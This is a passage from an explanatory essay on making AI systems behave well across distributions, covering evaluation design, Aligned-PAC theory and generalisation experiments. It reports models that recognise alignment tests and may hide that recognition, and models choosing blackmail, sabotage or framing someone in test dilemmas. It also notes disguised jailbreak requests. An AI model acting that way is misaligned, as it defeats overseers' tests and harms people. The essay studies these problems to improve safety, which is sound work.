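The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that developers may not be able to tell whether a behaviour is acceptable even when they can observe it. A system might take a long series of complicated actions in a field they don't understand, or give answers whose honesty they can't check. If developers reward bad behaviour by mistake, adding more distributions where this happens could make the system worse. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear which mistakes lead to which dangers, since a system that learns to cheat on its tasks may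 still not try to take over the world. He also expects the clearest catastrophes, such as sabotage, to violate almost any reasonable set of instructions. If so, defining these catastrophes may be easier than getting a system to avoid them.

### Systems that change their own inputs

The minimax formula treats the family as fixed, but people react to a deployed system. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests to a chatbot are harmful, and 2 of those 20 are disguised as fiction. The chatbot refuses the 18 undisguised ones, and half of those users try again with a disguise. Now 11 of 1,009 requests are disguised, so their share has risen from 0.2 to 1.1 percent. A family that lets the probability of any case rise at most fourfold does not cover this shift.

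The shift happened because the chatbot refused undisguised requests. A model that answered everything would not have caused it, so the developer cannot find the right distribution by observing an earlier, more permissive model. The family has to include the distribution of requests that the new model will cause. Collecting new data after each release helps, but people will also react to the model retrained on those data.

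### Situations that nobody can safely sample

To train on a distribution, the developer has to measure the model's loss on it. For the worst situations, this would mean giving an AI system a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe and seeing whether the system takes it. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". The developer has to train and test on safe inputs, but the system has to behave well on dangerous ones, where a single failure might leave no chance to try again.

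The problem gets worse as systems become more capable. If a system is good enough at hacking, running it on an ordinary computer network may be dangerous, so fewer inputs are safe to test. Other inputs are safe but unavailable, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer, or too slow to use often, such as tasks that take months.

Carlsmith does not think this makes the problem hopeless. He points out that he is confident his best friend would not kill him, although the friend has never had a good opportunity, and that engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. A system also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every conceivable one. Success on the first such inputs would be evidence that the method works, though each later move to more dangerous inputs would carry its own risk.

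Both comparisons rely on knowledge that developers mostly lack for AI systems. People know a lot about how their friends behave, and the engineers had well-tested physics. Carlsmith hopes that extensive experiments on AI behaviour could supply similar knowledge, because a developer can test a model on a huge number of safe inputs, change one detail at a time and repeat the test at little expense.

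### Models that recognise tests

A developer can replace a dangerous situation with a simulation, but this works only if the model behaves in the simulation as it would in the real situation. If a model can always tell the two apart, it can behave perfectly on every distribution in the family and still fail on every input in deployment. Adding more simulations does not help if they all contain the same giveaway.

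Test results can mislead the developer even if the model only imperfectly distinguishes tests from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when it classifies a situation as real, which it does in 1 percent of tests and 50 percent of real cases. The developer would then measure a 1 percent failure rate in tests, while the rate in use would be 50 percent.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour and had recognised that they were tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

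The figure greatly reduces what the tests can establish, though it is not evidence of deception, since a model that considers this possibility might behave the same way regardless. Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 tests and shows no suspicion in 40 of them. If the developer trusts all the tests, the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the developer trusts only those 40, the upper limit is about 7 percent.

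Even those 40 may not all be reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they recognise a test.

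More realistic tests can reduce the problem. AISI built a tool that simulates the conditions in which a company would use a model, and Souly and colleagues found that models could not reliably distinguish its tests from real use. This result covers the kind of work that the tool imitates. A situation that has never occurred is harder to simulate convincingly.

### Drawing requirements from a population

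No developer can list every situation that matters, which is why Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat the training requirements as a sample from a larger population. They call their framework Aligned-PAC learning. If (ℓ, D, τ) stands for a requirement's loss function, distribution and threshold, the aim is to find a model f with a low value of

probability, over requirements drawn from the population, that the average of ℓ(f, x) under D exceeds τ

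If the population contains a single requirement and the score is the average loss, this becomes ordinary PAC learning. With many requirements, the developer can weight road hazards as heavily as routine driving, no matter how rarely a car encounters them.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua check a finished model using the squared violation, which is 0 if the model meets a requirement and otherwise the square of the amount by which its average loss exceeds the threshold. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. The misalignment gap is the average squared violation over the population minus the average over the training requirements. A large gap means the training requirements make the model look better than it is.

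Their first theorem states how much testing is enough to estimate this gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

number of requirements N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε², examples of each k = 1/ε

Both numbers round up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the developer needs 3,506 requirements and 10 examples of each, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 3,506 new requirements from the population, run the model on 10 fresh examples of each, and average the squared violations.
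2. Pick a training requirement at random 3,506 times, allowing repeats, and do the same with 10 fresh examples each time.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

This takes 70,120 examples, half for each average. In each average, choosing the requirements at random adds an error of at most 0.025, by Hoeffding's inequality. Using only 10 examples per requirement adds at most another 0.025. The errors in the two averages therefore total at most 0.1.

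The second error arises because squaring turns noise into apparent violations. If a model's loss on each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is one half, the model exactly meets the requirement. But with 10 examples, its average loss will often exceed one half by chance, and the expected squared violation is 0.0125 instead of 0. Using more examples for each requirement reduces this bias, but testing more requirements does not.

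An accuracy of ε = 0.1 is coarse on a squared scale. Even if the model meets every training requirement, so that the estimated gap is 0, it could exceed every threshold in the population by 0.3 or fail one requirement in ten as badly as possible. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 70 million examples.

A second method needs a number of examples that grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. It tests most requirements on a single example and progressively fewer on larger samples to correct the bias. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can beat this rate in general. But for ε = 0.1, the constants in their proof give about 4 million examples, far more than the simple method needs. The second method needs fewer only when ε is below about 0.0015.

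This guarantee concerns an average over requirements, unlike a minimax guarantee. Suppose a catastrophic requirement makes up 1 in 10,000 of the population. There is a 70 percent chance that it does not appear among the 3,506 new requirements. If it appears once and the model fails it completely, the average rises by only 0.0003. The pass-or-fail certificate described earlier has the same weakness.

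The guarantee also depends on how the developer constructs the population. A collection of 10,000 requirements could consist mostly of small variations on a few themes and leave out important parts of the task. The theorems assume a fixed population, so they do not cover users who adapt to the model. As with an ordinary test set, a developer who uses the results to choose among models needs new requirements for the next check.

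### Training for every requirement at once

The objective is also hard to train on directly. A requirement is either met or violated, so a small change in the weights usually leaves the score unchanged and gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Squared violations give a direction, but estimates from small batches are biased for the reason just described.

The reweighting game described earlier avoids both problems, because each round only has to minimise a weighted average of the losses. One fresh example per requirement is enough to update the weights each round, since errors in individual measurements largely cancel over many rounds. With the 1,000 requirements and 32,000 rounds in the earlier calculation, the updates need about 32 million examples, on top of those used to train the models.

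Contradictory requirements violate the theorem's assumption that a single model can meet them all. Suppose the painkiller chatbot must refuse at most 10 percent of nurses and answer at most 10 percent of people who intend harm. With equal weights, the average loss is θ/2 + (1 − θ)/2 = 0.5 for every θ. A chatbot that met both requirements would have an average loss of at most 0.1, so no chatbot can meet both.

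The game can reveal such a conflict. If the weighted loss stays above the weighted threshold no matter how long the developer trains, either the requirements are contradictory or the training is too weak. The developer then has to relax a requirement, give the model more information or improve the training.

It is an open question how many training requirements a developer needs before success extends to new ones. For a finite class of models, the PAC bound applies with requirements in place of examples. But for the billion-weight network discussed earlier and 1,000 requirements, it only limits the gap between performance on training requirements and on new ones to about 2,350, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether good behaviour carries over to new requirements.

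### Does good behaviour carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to stop the misbehaviour in the agentic dilemmas. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and averaged the three rates.

| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
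| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More dilemmas with such discussion | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues got the better answers in the third and fourth rows by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be transparent and respect rules. They removed those instructions before training. The advice data differ more from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, but they worked as well as about 28 times as much data resembling the test. The model trained on them also did better on a broader automated assessment of alignment.

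Answer quality mattered a great deal. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

Training on near-copies of a test can therefore make the test's results misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. A developer who adds a known failure to the family may remove that failure without fixing the broader problem, and so lose the warning that the failure provided.

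More varied training data also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded software tools to ordinary training chats, and the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Such benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they tested a limited set of scenarios, mostly on smaller models, and cannot rule out others in which Claude would cause harm.

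Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents that portray AIs as aligned or misaligned. The misaligned documents made behaviour worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. In more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

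Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, offer a possible explanation, which builds on the underspecification described earlier. In an idealised Bayesian model of training, a simple solution can even win against a more accurate one. Training prefers the solution with the lower value of

n × average loss + λ × ln n

where n is the number of examples and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a simple but misaligned solution matches the intended one except on a rare distribution, which makes up 0.1 percent of the data and where its loss is higher by 1. Its average loss is then higher by 0.001. If its λ is lower by 10, training prefers it until n reaches about 117,000. If the rare distribution made up half the data and nothing else changed, about 90 examples would be enough to favour the intended solution.

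These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because real training is not Bayesian and λ depends on the data. They suggest that adding a distribution to the family can matter even if the data already contain a few examples of it, because minimax training gives that distribution more weight. If the family omits the distribution, the two solutions have the same loss, and training always favors the simpler one.

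### Defining the family by diversity

One way to avoid listing distributions is to include every sufficiently varied one. Loukas and colleagues start from a domain of possible inputs and include every distribution over it whose entropy is at most γ below that of the uniform distribution. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the domain, and the uniform distribution is the most even. This family is a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius γ around the uniform distribution instead of the training distribution.

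For zero-one loss, uniform training data provably give the best worst-case guarantee for every γ, as long as the classifier reaches the same average error on whichever distribution it trains on. Suppose 99 percent of the training data come from one half of the domain and 1 percent from the other. A classifier with 1 percent error could be wrong about the entire second half, and would then always fail on a distribution spread evenly over that half, which has an entropy gap of 0.69. After uniform training with the same 1 percent error, the worst-case error at γ = 0.69 is at most about 30 percent.

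The bound gets worse quickly as the family widens. If a classifier has 1 percent error on uniform data, the bound is about 37 percent for γ = 1. Once γ reaches 4.6, the family includes a distribution containing only the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

For language models, the result depends heavily on the choice of domain. Most random token strings are gibberish, so ordinary text is very far from uniform. By the earlier figures for GPT-2, the gap is about 11 bits per token, or 338 bits for a 30-token prompt. A family wide enough to include ordinary prompts then gives a useful guarantee only if the error on random strings is below roughly 10^−100. Loukas and colleagues suggest restricting the domain to natural objects when data is plentiful, but someone still has to decide which texts count as natural.

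Another proposal is to keep a fine-tuned model close to its starting point. The supporting theorem bounds the model's worst-case error by its training error plus twice a measure of how far fine-tuning has moved it. But the theorem requires a starting point that gives every answer equal probability. A model can improve on random guessing only by moving away from that point, which always adds more to the bound than the lower training error subtracts. The bound therefore never falls below the error rate of random guessing, although staying close to a good pretrained model may still help in practice.

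The theorem on uniform data also does not account for any knowledge of where the system will be used. A hospital that knows which scanners it owns has no reason to train equally on every scanner in the world.

### Searching for missing situations

Developers can search for situations that belong in the family instead of fixing it in advance. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues propose automatically finding "bad contexts", prompts that cause a model to behave badly. They think this may be easier than uncovering a model's hidden knowledge, because a developer can confirm a bad context by looking at the model's output. The search probably requires tools that examine the model's internals. It could also take a lot of computing power, but a developer could run it occasionally and train less compute-intensive models to imitate the results.

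No current method does this reliably. One group built a benchmark for the search and improved an existing method by having other AI models rewrite parts of the prompt so that it stays fluent and still triggers the behaviour.

Fluency matters because a sufficiently powerful search over all inputs can probably make any language model say almost anything. By one estimate, an attacker who controls the internal representation of a single token can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50 percent chance of success. If the family included every such input, no model would have a low worst-case loss. The search therefore has to exclude artificial inputs without excluding the jailbreaks that real attackers use, and nobody has precisely defined the difference.

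Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent, given a description of the intended behaviour, could propose requirements, write examples and thresholds for them, and look for gaps by studying the failures of earlier models. If the agent and the model were trained similarly, they may share blind spots, and the agent would then omit situations that the model handles badly. An agent that adapts to the model's failures may find more useful requirements, but it does not draw them from a fixed population, so the validation theorem does not apply to them. A developer could use such an agent for training and keep a separate, fixed source of requirements for the final test.
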